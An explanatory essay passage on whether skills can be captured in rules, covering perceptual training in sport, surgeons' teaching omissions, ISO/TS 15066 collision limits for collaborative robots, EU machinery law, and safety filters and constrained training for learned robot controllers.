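Horsey argues that experts who feel they recognise something as a whole are using separate cues. His best evidence comes from reading. When experimenters asked people whether a word named a flower and then showed them "rows", which sounds like "rose", many said yes because they had turned the letters into sounds without noticing. This shows that people can be wrong about how they recognise things, though it doesn't prove that chick sexers work the same way.

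Horsey also tells a story about birdwatchers, who use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them name a bird too far away to see in detail. A crowd once gathered to see a wader whose jizz nobody recognised. When it came closer, it turned out to be a very common species that had lost its tail. A robot that judges workers by their overall movement could be confused in the same way by someone with a limp or a heavy coat.

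### Teaching players to read a serve

Tennis players often have to start moving before they can see where a serve is going. To find out what they can learn from the server's body, researchers film a serve and cut the clip to black, often at or before racket contact. The viewer then predicts where the ball will go. This method is called temporal occlusion, and moving the cut earlier or later shows when the useful information becomes available. For training, researchers replay the whole clip after each prediction so that the viewer can see where the ball went.

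*Accelerating Visual Anticipation in Sport Through Temporal Occlusion Training* (Müller, Morris-Binelli and colleagues, 2024) combined 12 studies of such training, with 248 participants in total. Trained players improved by 1.21 standard deviations more than untrained ones. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of this size would lift an average player above about 89% of the group's original scores. The advantage also appeared in tests on the field, so the players had learned more than how to watch videos. Müller and colleagues could not tell whether unsuccessful studies had gone unpublished. They also pooled training with and without stated rules, so their result does not show which works better.

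Farrow and Abernethy tried to settle this in 2002 with four groups of players, which Triolet and Benguigui (2025) describe in *Anticipation training for expert tennis players when facing a specific player*. One group watched videos of serves while an instructor explained how the server's movements relate to the ball's direction. Another watched the same videos but only estimated each serve's speed, which kept their attention on the server without giving them any rules. A placebo group watched ordinary tennis, and a control group watched nothing. Farrow and Abernethy reported that only the players who had estimated speeds became significantly better at predicting direction.

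Jackson (2003), in *Evaluating the evidence for implicit perceptual learning*, reanalysed the data and reached a very different conclusion. The groups had differed before the training began, which made it hard to compare them afterwards. The players who heard the rules had improved significantly. For clips that ended by the time the racket hit the ball, the placebo group, who had only watched tennis, had the largest average gain. Farrow and Abernethy published a reply in the same issue of the journal. Two years later, Jackson and Farrow wrote a paper together, *Implicit perceptual training* (2005), which still treated it as an open question whether such skills can or should be taught without rules.

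Research on football also leaves open whether players learn better with rules or without them. Zhao, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of video-based training on anticipation and decision-making in football players*, reviewed ten studies and concluded that both methods work. In the two studies that compared the methods directly, players given rules became more accurate and players taught without rules did not. But both studies fitted all the training into a day, which favours rules because people can learn a rule in a minute. In two other studies, novices taught without rules improved over about a week, but neither study included a group that learned rules. In one of the direct comparisons, players given rules also took longer to answer. A goalkeeper has about 0.4 seconds to reach a penalty, so a rule that improves accuracy but slows the response may not lead to more saves.

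Showing people where to look may not be enough to teach them a perceptual skill. In *The Role of Verbal Instruction and Visual Guidance in Training Pattern Recognition*, North, Hope and Williams (2017) told some amateur footballers to watch the central attackers in film clips, highlighted information on the screen for others, and gave a third group no guidance. They deliberately did not explain what the attackers' movements meant. Neither kind of guidance significantly affected how well players recognised passages of play, and nobody became better at predicting the next pass. The chick sheet, by contrast, described both where to look and how to interpret what was there.

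Rules may work best when combined with practice, as Polanyi's view of maxims would suggest. The review *Perceptual-cognitive training in basketball* found mixed results overall, but in one of its studies, players benefited most clearly when they received instruction about cues on the court and also practised with simulated play. Skilled players may gain less from any method. *Perceptual training using explicit and implicit instructional techniques* reports that four weeks of training, with or without rules, gave skilled basketball players no significant advantage over other groups.

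In Triolet and Benguigui's study, expert tennis players learned something from examples that a general rule would probably have missed. The players, all of national or international standard, watched clips that stopped 340 milliseconds before the opponent hit the ball. Thirteen of them trained on 72 clips of one opponent, with a replay after each guess but no advice, and afterwards predicted that opponent's shots more accurately. Thirteen others trained on a dozen different opponents and did not improve. The first group may have learned the opponent's habits, such as a preference for playing across the court, or some detail of his posture, but Triolet and Benguigui could not tell which. The tests had only 12 clips each, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Still, a robot that works with the same person every day might learn things about that person that a general rule for workers would not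 contain.

These results do not support the general prediction that examples pass on more than instructions. Instructions worked well when someone knew the answer and could state it briefly, while examples helped with a particular person's habits. The chick experiment does not compare the two fairly, because the group without instructions never learned which of its answers were right.

### Stated rules under pressure

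Another reason psychologists doubt stated rules is that the rules may fail when a person is anxious. According to the review *Choking under pressure*, beginners follow steps they can put into words, and practice turns these steps into fast habits that need little attention. Pressure makes people worry about performing correctly, so they go back to controlling each step and disrupt the habit. *Conscious motor processing and the pressure performance relationship* calls this "reinvestment" of explicit knowledge. If the theory is right, a person who never learned the steps in words has no such knowledge to reinvest.

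Triolet and Benguigui cite an experiment on tennis players by Smeeton and colleagues that fits the theory. Players who were given rules improved faster than players who had to discover the cues themselves, but their gains held up less well under pressure. A third group, who knew where to look but had to work out what the cues meant, learned as quickly as the first group, and their gains held up better under pressure. The groups were small, with ten players or fewer in each.

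The way people practise seems to matter as much as the rules. Daniels, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Combining explicit learning instructions and high pressure simulations during practice prevents choking*, taught a movement skill either with explicit rules or with an analogy, and had people practise with high or low pressure. Everyone then took a high-pressure test:

| Teaching and practice | Average error in the test |
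|---|---|
| Explicit rules, high-pressure practice | 7.2 cm |
| Analogy, high-pressure practice | 9.8 cm |
| Analogy, low-pressure practice | 10.1 cm |
| Explicit rules, low-pressure practice | 14.0 cm |

Explicit rules therefore produced both the best and the worst results. A factory that gives workers a written rule for when to press a robot's stop button should probably also have them practise applying it under time pressure.

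Some people may also be more prone to this problem than others. *Conscious monitoring and control (reinvestment) in surgical performance under pressure* reports that surgical trainees who tend to monitor their own movements were less able to speed up when time was short. The trainees differed in temperament, not in the instructions they received, so the result does not show that rules caused the difficulty.

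The prediction that consciously controlling the parts of a movement damages the whole needs more direct evidence. Many coaches believe that people perform better when they attend to the effect of a movement, such as the flight of a ball, than when they attend to their own limbs. *Reporting bias, not external focus* (McKay, 2024) combined the experiments on this belief and corrected for the tendency to publish only positive results. The average benefit shrank to little or nothing. For immediate performance, the data were 5.75 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The effect varied considerably between studies, for reasons nobody has identified. Much of this research also concerns learners, while Polanyi was writing about accomplished pianists. His pianist may well falter, especially when nervous, but the evidence does not show that most people falter when they attend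 to their own movements.

### What surgeons leave out

Surgeons still teach many procedures by demonstrating them and talking as they work. For *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three specialists teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. An investigator then watched the film with each surgeon and asked about the decisions behind each stage, in a structured interview called cognitive task analysis. From the answers, the researchers listed 26 essential steps and, separately, the decisions involved, then checked how many of each the surgeons had mentioned while teaching.

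The most thorough surgeon mentioned 61% of the steps but explained how to carry out only 50%. The other two explained 30% and 26%. None of the three described more than 43% of the decisions, although their department considered them outstanding teachers.

The surgeons might have left things out to avoid overloading a beginner. Sullivan and colleagues tried to guard against this by asking them afterwards to describe the procedure in full and add anything they had omitted. A more serious limitation is that the lists came from interviews with the same three surgeons. The lists also omit anything that none of them could put into words, even with prompting, so the true share they left out could be higher.

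A later study from the same university, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), used a better list of the steps in a cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon opens an airway through the front of the neck. Interviews with three additional surgeons helped establish the complete list. On average, the three surgeons who were teaching left out 71% of the medical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. They explained how to perform an action only 13% of the time. In the interviews, they described 44% of the steps without prompting and 66% with it.

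In Collins's terms, the knowledge that prompting recovered was relational, because the surgeons could state it once asked the right question. The remaining third may include steps these surgeons perform but cannot describe, or steps they do not use at all. An interviewer can fill some of the gaps by talking to several experts, since they do not all forget the same things.

The prediction that experts leave out cues they use therefore has better support in these two studies than in the experiments on watching movement, though mostly for steps and decisions. Both studies had only three teaching surgeons. Neither hid or altered individual cues to find out which ones the surgeons relied on, so they cannot show how much remains tacit after a good interview.

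Structured interviewing takes a lot of time, but it seems to help learners. Sullivan and colleagues spent about 30 hours on one procedure. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites a study of hip replacement in which training based on such interviews reduced both errors and operating time. Militello helped develop a simplified version, published in 1998, for people without a background in psychology, and has since used interviews with experts to design training in recognising sepsis. In *Developing cognitive task analysis and the importance of socio-cognitive competence/insight* (2018), Gore, Banks and McDowall describe teaching 25 petroleum-additive engineers to interview their expert colleagues. A robot manufacturer could similarly teach its staff to interview its most experienced assembly workers.

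### Asking, analysing and measuring

An engineer can get three different rules for the same skill, depending on the method. Chick sexers asked for their rule say that males are round and females are pointy, or talk about the many types they have learned. One put the number at 45 for each sex, while another had heard of more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar's analysis of Carlson's circles produced a rule that a novice could use within a minute. It also reproduced many of the professionals' mistakes, which is a drawback if the aim is accuracy rather than agreement with experts. The sexers cut open a disputed chick to learn its true sex, and a researcher with enough of those results could look for a rule that corrects the experts.

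The same choice arises with a robot that steadies patients. Nurses can list the signs that a patient is about to fall, and a structured interview will lengthen the list. Surveys that ask experts what robot standards should contain also depend on what the experts can put into words. An engineer will need to test the nurses' judgement or use sensors to find signs that the nurses use without mentioning or have never noticed.

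Interviews are least useful when a rule needs a number. One decision on Sullivan and colleagues' list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. A trainee who reads this learns that there is a limit and can develop a feel for it under supervision, but a robot needs the limit in newtons, so somebody has to measure how much force the body can take.

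## Measured limits on force, pressure, speed and distance

The case for written safety rules is strongest for collisions. How badly a robot arm hurts someone depends mainly on its mass, its speed, the shape of the part that hits and the part of the body it hits, regardless of what the person was about to do. Since 2016, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066 has listed the forces and pressures a robot may exert on different parts of the body. Anyone with a suitable gauge can check whether a robot exceeds them.

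### Pressing on volunteers until it hurts

The specification's pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study described in *Pressure pain thresholds*. The researchers tested 100 healthy people, 57 of them men, aged 18 to 66. Using an algometer, they pressed a probe against the skin at 29 places on the body, three times each, in random order. A film recorded how the pressure varied across the probe's face, so the researchers could test whether pain depends on peak pressure.

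The Mainz tests covered slow pressing with a small, hard probe. The specification relied on figures from earlier literature for sudden strikes and for pushes with a broad, padded surface. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* (Behrens, Pliske and colleagues, 2022) describes those figures as preliminary and unverified. Behrens and his colleagues tested 112 people of working age at 28 of the specification's 29 body locations. Doctors ruled out the neck muscle because a blow there could disrupt nerves that serve essential functions.

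To imitate slow pinching, an operator turned a crank that pushed a probe into a volunteer's body at one millimetre per second. The volunteer fully pressed a handheld switch when the pressure began to feel slightly painful, and the probe sprang back. To imitate a collision, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms against the volunteer. They increased its speed in steps of 0.05 metres per second, or 0.01 for the head, until the volunteer said "stop". The true threshold lay between the last two blows, so they took the midpoint.

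The researchers used two probes, an aluminium block 14 millimetres square with rounded edges and a foam disc 30 millimetres across. The volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. None of the tests caused even a slight injury.

### Choosing a limit

The force at which pain began varied greatly among the volunteers. When the foam disc pressed slowly on the forearm muscle, the average was 83 newtons, with a standard deviation of 45. At the temple, the average was 48 newtons, with a standard deviation of 46. A limit has to be a single number, so whoever sets it must decide which people it should protect from pain.

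Behrens and colleagues fitted a curve to the results for each place. It gives the share of people who feel pain at a force of *F* newtons or less:

share = 1 / (1 + e^−((ln *F* − *m*) / *s*))

Here *m* is the natural logarithm of the median threshold, and *s* describes how much people's thresholds vary. For slow pressing on the forearm with the foam disc, *s* is 0.26 and *m* is 4.14 plus 0.25 times the proportion of men in the group. In a workforce that is 70% male, half the people would feel pain at about 75 newtons.

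The researchers set their proposed limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds, the level used for the specification's pressure limits. For the forearm, this gives 99 newtons, which they rounded to 100. At the 75th percentile, three in four people feel pain. A limit that spared 95% of the same workforce from pain would be about 35 newtons. The 75th percentile would be 84 newtons for a group of women and 107 for a group of men. The right limit depends on how much discomfort an employer may reasonably impose, which the measurements do not determine.

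The choice is less harsh than it sounds because these thresholds are for slight pain. Behrens and colleagues cite studies suggesting that bruising or swelling begins at roughly three times the pain threshold. They also ask whether pain-based limits are too cautious, given how much they slow robots. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, a study of 40 healthy men, also supports a margin between pain and injury. The men began to feel pain below the specification's limits and reached the most pain they could bear above them. Very few of those who reached that point had even minor bruises.

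The disagreement about pressures is more troubling. Behrens and colleagues repeated the Mainz pinching tests on 11 people with the same design of probe. At the 90th percentile, the Mainz pressures were on average 2.8 times as high as theirs. For the abdominal muscle, the Mainz figure was 335 newtons per square centimetre and theirs was 49. Behrens and colleagues doubt the higher figure because soft tissue should spread the load over at least a square centimetre. That would imply a force of about 335 newtons, but the Mainz researchers reported only 36. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, a study of 90 Korean men, found pressures only about 20% above the Magdeburg figures on average.

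A study of 11 people is too small to overturn one of 100. But if the Mainz pressures are too high, so are the limits based on them, and for soft parts of the body the error could be larger than the margin between pain and bruising. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested impacts on 37 people, also found large differences between studies and attributed them to the conditions of contact. Better measurements could settle this dispute without anyone having to put a skill into words.

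### Keeping the robot at a distance

An engineer can either prevent collisions or keep their force and pressure below the limits, as *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces* (2021) explains. The first method is called speed and separation monitoring. Sensors track how close people are, and the robot slows down or stops before anyone can reach it. ISO/TS 15066 calculates the minimum distance by adding six terms:

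*S* = *H* + *R* + *B* + *C* + *Z*₁ + *Z*₂

- *H* is how far the person can move towards the robot before it has stopped: the person's speed multiplied by the system's reaction time plus the robot's stopping time. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the engineer assumes 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.
- *R* is how far the robot moves towards the person while the system is still reacting.
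- *B* is how far the robot moves while braking.
- *C* is how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- *Z*₁ is the possible error in the person's measured position.
- *Z*₂ is the possible error in the robot's position.

Suppose a robot arm moves towards a person at 1 metre per second, its safety system reacts in 0.1 seconds and its brakes then take 0.3 seconds to stop it. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.64 metres in that time (*H*). The arm travels 0.1 metres before it starts braking (*R*) and, with steady braking, another 0.15 metres before it stops (*B*). If the allowance for a person reaching in before the sensor detects them (*C*) is 0.1 metres, and the errors in measuring the person's and the robot's positions are 0.05 and 0.01 metres, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 1.05 metres away.

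The person's own movement accounts for most of that distance. The formula gives the same result for a worker walking past as for one about to grab the arm, so the robot does not have to infer a person's intentions. It does assume that people approach at no more than 1.6 metres per second, which someone running or falling towards the robot may exceed. It also makes handovers impossible, because a person cannot take a wrench from a moving robot that has to stay a metre away.

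### Allowing contact but limiting its force

The second method, power and force limiting, permits contact, and an engineer using it has to distinguish two kinds. In *transient* contact, the standards' term for a brief impact, the robot strikes a person's arm and the arm recoils. In *quasi-static* contact, the robot keeps pressing, perhaps trapping the arm against a bench, which engineers call *clamping*.

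For contacts shorter than half a second, the specification doubles the permitted force everywhere except on the skull, forehead and face. The Magdeburg experiments roughly support this. With the foam disc, the limits for impacts averaged 1.8 times those for slow pressing, but the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7. Doubling therefore seems too generous for some parts of the body and too strict for others.

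A robot can't control the force of a collision directly, so engineers convert the force limit into a speed limit. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) set out the derivation in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, treating the robot as a mass *m*ᵣ, the body part as a mass *m*ₕ and the flesh between them as a spring of stiffness *k*.

1. The robot arrives at speed *v* and compresses the flesh. At the point of greatest compression, both masses move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, that speed is *m*ᵣ*v* / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).
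2. By then, the two masses have lost kinetic energy equal to ½ · *v*² · *m*ᵣ*m*ₕ / (*m*ᵣ + *m*ₕ).
3. The compressed flesh has stored this energy. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² / 2*k*.
4. Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within *F*:

*v* = (*F* / √*k*) · √(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

Take a robot that might hit a worker's forearm. ISO/TS 15066 permits 160 newtons on the lower arm for lasting contact, and so 320 for a brief impact. It sets the stiffness at 40,000 newtons per metre and the effective mass at 2 kilograms. A forearm weighs only about 1.4 kilograms, but part of the upper arm and shoulder moves with it. For the robot, the specification takes half the mass of the moving parts and adds the load. Zanella and colleagues calculate 5.545 kilograms for a Franka Emika Panda, a light robot arm, with nothing in its grip. The speed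 limit is then

*v* = (320 / √40,000) · √(1/5.545 + 1/2) = 1.32 metres per second

This agrees with the limit Zanella and colleagues obtain for the same robot and body part. If the robot carries the three-kilogram wrench, its effective mass rises to 8.545 kilograms and the limit falls to 1.26.

Clamping makes a bigger difference. The specification applies the lower force limit to it, which halves the empty robot's speed limit to 0.66 metres per second. Zanella and colleagues object that the calculation still assumes the forearm can recoil. A trapped arm behaves as if it had infinite mass, so 1/*m*ₕ should be zero, which lowers the limit to 0.34 metres per second. By the same formula, a robot hitting a trapped forearm at 0.66 metres per second would exert about 311 newtons, nearly twice the permitted 160.

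The formula greatly simplifies the body, so engineers also measure real collisions. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) compared impacts at 0.2 to 0.7 metres per second with a limit of 280 newtons for the first half second and 140 newtons after that. None of the robots exceeded the first limit, including an ordinary industrial robot that failed to detect the collision. For robots with soft padding, the formula predicted safe speeds more accurately when it included the padding's softness.

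Engineers can also combine the two methods. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes robots that monitor distance while people are far away and switch to force limiting when someone comes near. Without this switch, a force-limited robot has to move slowly even in an empty room.

### What changed in 2025

The international standard for robot installations, ISO 10218-2, incorporated the material from ISO/TS 15066 in 2025. According to Zanella and colleagues, it kept the limits for both kinds of contact unchanged, so the doubts about the Mainz pressures apply to the new standard too.

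The revision changed the surrounding requirements more than the numerical limits. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (2023) lists four kinds of collaborative operation in the old specification: stopping the robot while a person is present, guiding it by hand, monitoring distance and limiting force. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists only the last three for the new standard. It also describes a new class for very weak robots, whose control systems have to meet less demanding requirements.

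Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the part of the standard for robot manufacturers now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 version. Both parts add cybersecurity requirements. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* explains that the revision also brought in guidance on grippers, tools and loading by hand from separate technical reports. This guidance matters because a gripper or tool can make a gentle arm dangerous.

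### What the risk assessor has to decide

An engineer must decide which row of the force table applies before using it. Standards leave such decisions to a risk assessment, in which an assessor lists the ways a machine could hurt people, including through foreseeable misuse, and judges how likely and how serious each one is. The assessor must then reduce the risks, preferably by changing the design, otherwise with guards and safety devices, and only as a last resort with warnings.

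The assessor's most important decision is which part of the body the robot might hit. For the Panda arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate a limit of 0.15 metres per second for an impact on the face and 0.10 if the head could be trapped. Most factories do not have sensors that can reliably tell a face from a forearm. Even if the arm never rises above waist height, a worker who bends down to pick up a bolt puts their face in its path. Behrens and colleagues also warn that pain thresholds vary even within small areas of skin, so a limit is strictly valid only for the spot tested.

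Whether a person can pull away depends on the room as well as the robot. An assessor can look for benches, walls and other machines that might trap an arm, but the assessment is out of date once somebody parks a trolley next to the robot.

An assessor must consider the tool separately. Zanella and colleagues show that, when pressure is the limiting factor, the permitted speed is proportional to the contact area, so a wrench that touches the skin with half the area must move at half the speed. The specification does not allow sharp shapes on a collaborative robot, and Behrens and colleagues cite work that classes a contact area of half a square centimetre as sharp. The assessor therefore has to anticipate how the robot will hold the wrench and which edge will be in front. With a learned controller, the grip may vary from one handover to the next.

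The assessor also has to estimate the robot's effective mass. Zanella and colleagues report that the half-mass rule is often too cautious, but in some arm positions it underestimates the mass and so permits too high a speed.

The volunteers were healthy adults of working age, so it is doubtful whether their limits suit a frail person. Cámara, Gharbo and Egloff note in *Age and Gender as Factors of Pressure Sensitivity of Pain-Free Persons* that earlier studies found women and elderly people more sensitive to pressure, though by inconsistent amounts. An engineer might allow for greater sensitivity by choosing a lower percentile. But the limits also assume that pain comes before injury, which may not hold for someone with fragile bones or numb feet.

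The limits also don't cover loss of balance. Wu, Hackney and Ting's dancer changed people's steps with forces less than an eighth of what the specification permits on a forearm, so a robot could push a patient over without exceeding any limit in the table. The ISO standard excludes places open to non-working adults, so an engineer building a robot to steady patients can't rely on it. Zanella and colleagues point out that even in a factory, the standards give little guidance on prolonged contact, such as when a person and a robot carry a load together, which could strain joints and muscles without any collision.

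### Do numeric limits need a skilled user?

On Polanyi's account, a written rule should work only for a user who can already recognise the cases it names. A speed limit of 0.10 metres per second is evidence against this prediction. A robot can follow the limit without being able to recognise a face, a forearm or a bench, and the limit protects healthy adults in blunt collisions if the measurements behind it are sound. The prediction fails for worst-case limits like this one because they name no cases.

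The faster limits apply only in specified cases. A robot may move at 1.32 metres per second only if it can hit nothing more delicate than a forearm and the forearm is free to recoil, and a sensor or an assessor has to establish both conditions. In this example, recognising the case correctly lets the robot move 13 times faster. Engineers can therefore do without recognition if they accept a very slow robot. Polanyi's examples do not suggest this possibility, since a cyclist who rides slowly still has to balance.

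Assessors are people using a written rule, so the prediction applies to them more directly. A phrase such as "foreseeable misuse" is a maxim in Polanyi's sense, because it helps most when the reader already knows how people misuse machines. Zanella and colleagues say that ambiguities in the standards may make risk assessments inconsistent and cause assessors to underestimate hazards. Polanyi would expect this, but unclear wording can mislead experts too. A proper test would compare the hazards that beginners and experienced assessors find when given the same standard and robot.

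### European law on machines that learn

From 20 January 2027, manufacturers who sell machines in Europe must comply with the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive and sets specific requirements for machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Their control systems must keep them within a defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machines at any time. Safety software must record data about its safety-related decisions, and these records must be kept for a year. Manufacturers must set the limits of safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning.

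The law therefore allows a robot's behaviour to develop through training but requires its safety limits to stay fixed. Keeping a learned controller within those limits is a separate engineering problem.

A summary by the European Parliament lists six categories of product that an outside body must assess, not just the manufacturer. One is safety components that use machine learning and have fully or partially self-evolving behaviour. A camera system that learns to detect people and stop the arm could fall into this category. A learned controller that only moves the arm might fall outside it if a conventional force limiter protects people.

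The regulation does not define "self-evolving", however. The testing company Intertek (2025) asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after delivery or also those that finish training beforehand, as most do. On the narrower reading, a vision-language-action model would not have to meet the special requirements if its developers fixed its weights before selling it, even though the weights would be just as hard to interpret.

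Under the EU's AI Act, AI that performs a safety function in a machine would have faced separate requirements for high-risk systems. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took machinery out of that regime. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. Until then, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full, and manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

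Trade unions object to the change. Writing for the European Trade Union Confederation, Ståhl and Romani (2026) say in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that it leaves AI-specific safeguards for machinery unresolved for two years. They imagine a forklift whose automatic brake fails to detect a worker stepping out from behind some boxes, with no record of what went wrong.

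The gap is smaller than this suggests. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the same law postponed the AI Act's requirements for AI built into products until 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. But those requirements had been due a year earlier, and nobody yet knows how completely the Commission will reproduce them. Ståhl and Romani are also right that a technical standard cannot create a protection that the law does not require.

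They also worry about how lawmakers define a safety component. According to the 2026 law, software has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software intended solely for automation or convenience does not count. If the Commission brings this definition into the machinery rules, a manufacturer could avoid the strictest requirements by describing the software that controls when a robot releases a wrench as automation, even though a badly timed release could drop three kilograms of steel on somebody's foot.

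## Robot experiments with constraints written as formulas

Engineers can keep a learned controller within fixed limits by correcting each movement just before the robot makes it, penalising violations during training, or having a separate program switch the robot to a safer mode. Researchers have tested these methods mostly in simulation, with household objects as obstacles. They do not report having a real person within the robot's reach in any of the experiments below.

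### A filter that limits the approach speed

A control barrier function is a formula for how far a robot is from breaking a constraint. Its value is positive while the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Suppose a gripper must stay at least 0.3 metres from a worker's face. If *d* is the distance between them in metres, the function is

*h* = *d* − 0.3

If the filter only required *h* to stay positive, the robot could rush to the boundary and brake too late. The filter therefore also limits how fast *h* may shrink:

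rate of change of *h* ≥ −*α* · *h*

The constant *α* sets how quickly the robot may use up its remaining margin. With *α* at 2 per second and a worker who stands still, the approach speed *v* must satisfy

*v* ≤ 2 · (*d* − 0.3)

The robot may approach at 1.0 metre per second when it is 0.8 metres away, and at 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.4 metres away. At 0.3 metres, it may not approach any further. If it started 0.8 metres away and always approached at the maximum permitted speed, it would be 0.48 metres away after half a second and 0.37 metres away after one second, and would never reach 0.3 metres.

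The filter repeats the same steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a movement.
2. Perception software estimates the distance from camera images.
3. The filter calculates the highest permitted approach speed.
4. If the proposed movement is within the limit, the robot carries it out unchanged. If not, the filter finds the permitted movement that differs least from the proposed one.

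At 0.4 metres, for example, the controller might propose moving towards the worker at 0.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.3. The filter would cut the first speed to 0.2 and leave the second unchanged. The filter needs only the proposed movement, not the reason for it, so it works with a controller that nobody can interpret.

If the robot starts in a safe position and obeys the limit at every moment, *h* can never become negative. This mathematical proof covers every movement the controller could propose, but it holds only for the *estimated* distance. If the camera overestimates the distance by 0.1 metres, a face 0.4 metres away seems to be 0.5 metres away, and the filter permits 0.4 metres per second, twice the correct speed. If the error persists, the gripper can come within 0.2 metres of the face while the software still calculates 0.3. An engineer who knew that the error never exceeded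 0.1 metres could raise the minimum distance to 0.4, but no such margin helps if the software fails to detect the worker.

The calculation also assumed that the worker stood still. If the worker approaches at speed *w*, the limit becomes

*v* ≤ 2 · (*d* − 0.3) − *w*

When a worker 0.8 metres away walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second (the speed the safety standard assumes), the result is −0.6, so the robot has to back away at 0.6 metres per second. If there is a wall behind the robot, it may have no permitted movement left. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* triggers an emergency stop in such cases.

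### From a camera image to a distance

To use the formula, software has to turn a picture into positions and shapes. The filter in *VLSA* first gives the instruction and a picture of the scene to a model that handles both images and language, which names the one object most likely to get in the way, such as a red milk carton. A second program locates that object in the picture. The software then uses depth readings to represent the object as a cloud of points in space, and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses them. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and the gap between the two ellipsoids replaces *d* − 0.3 in the formula.

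The researchers tested this filter in 1,600 simulated runs with π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model. The robot avoided collisions in 17.1% of runs without the filter and 68.9% with it. The share of completed tasks also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, because a robot that knocks over an obstacle often blocks its own way. The researchers also showed the filter working on a real arm in two tasks, again with objects as obstacles.

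Despite the proof, almost a third of the simulated runs ended in a collision. The researchers mainly blame the perception software, which sometimes chose the wrong object, misjudged its position or underestimated its size. To remove stray readings, the software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, which can cut off part of a real obstacle. The safety filter also protects only the gripper, so the robot's elbow can still hit something.

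Naming the obstacle takes so long that this filter does it only once, at the start of a run. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* instead updates the positions 20 times a second, using information from inside the controller. Controllers like π0.5 contain attention heads, parts of the network that give some regions of an image more weight than others. One head reliably gave most weight to the object the robot was about to reach for. The filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If no object clearly gets more weight than the others, it treats them all as obstacles.

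The researchers tested the filter in simulation with obstacles that moved for 1.5 seconds and then stopped. On average across four groups of tasks, the robot collided in 71% of runs with a filter that located the obstacle only at the start, and in 27% with the new filter. The researchers had deliberately chosen a speed at which a competent filter should succeed. Because they simplified the formula, they describe their constraint as a practical safety margin, not a formal guarantee.

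These tests did not involve people. If a robot with this filter handed a worker a wrench, the worker's hand would become the target, and the filter would stop protecting it. The hand would then need some other protection, such as a limit on the robot's contact force.

### Training under a cost limit

An engineer can also build a constraint into the controller's training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, first wrote down unsafe events as logical conditions. These included hitting an obstacle that the robot had seen earlier but that was now out of view, damaging a fragile object while picking up its neighbour, and touching a hot stove. Each violation adds 1 to the cost of a run. Training then looks for the controller with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit *b*. It does this by combining the two into a single score:

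score = reward − *λ* · (cost − *b*)

The number *λ* is the penalty for each violation. Training raises it while the average number of violations is above the limit and lowers it, though never below zero, when the average is under the limit. Suppose a shortcut earns 3 extra points of reward but causes 4 violations. With a penalty of 0.5, the shortcut adds 1 point to the score, so training encourages it. Once the penalty reaches 1, the shortcut subtracts a point, and training discourages it. With a fixed penalty, the engineer would have to guess the right value in advance, and none of the fixed values that Zhang and colleagues tried both kept violations within the limit and completed as many tasks as the adjustable penalty did.

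The limit on violations was 20% of the number recorded for a controller trained only for success. For a task in which the robot searches a home for an object, this came to about 2.3 violations per run. The percentage is a convention among researchers and does not depend on how many collisions a household would accept.

In simulated homes, the average number of violations per run in the search task fell from 12.4 to 1.9, while the success rate rose from 82% to 87%. Across three kinds of task, violations fell by 84% on average. In the hardest task, finding an object and then picking it up, the robot still averaged eight violations per run. The hazards were furniture and objects, both in simulation and in a demonstration with a real robot.

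A limit on expected cost also allows an occasional very bad run. A robot that commits 20 violations in one run and none in the next nine stays within a limit of 2. In practice, the cost of the worst run was only about a thirty-fifth of the baseline's worst. But nothing enforces the limit after training. When Zhang and colleagues changed the colours in the pick-up task, the average cost rose from 0.4 to 1.8, still well below the baseline's 7.1 under normal conditions.

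*ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to overcome the weakness of average limits. During training, its software estimates from images which situations the robot can still keep safe. Within that region it rewards progress on the task, and near the edge it trains the robot to recover. Across five benchmarks, this reduced the cost by a further 57% compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 13 percentage points. But because the region is an estimate, there is no proof for it like the one for a control barrier function.

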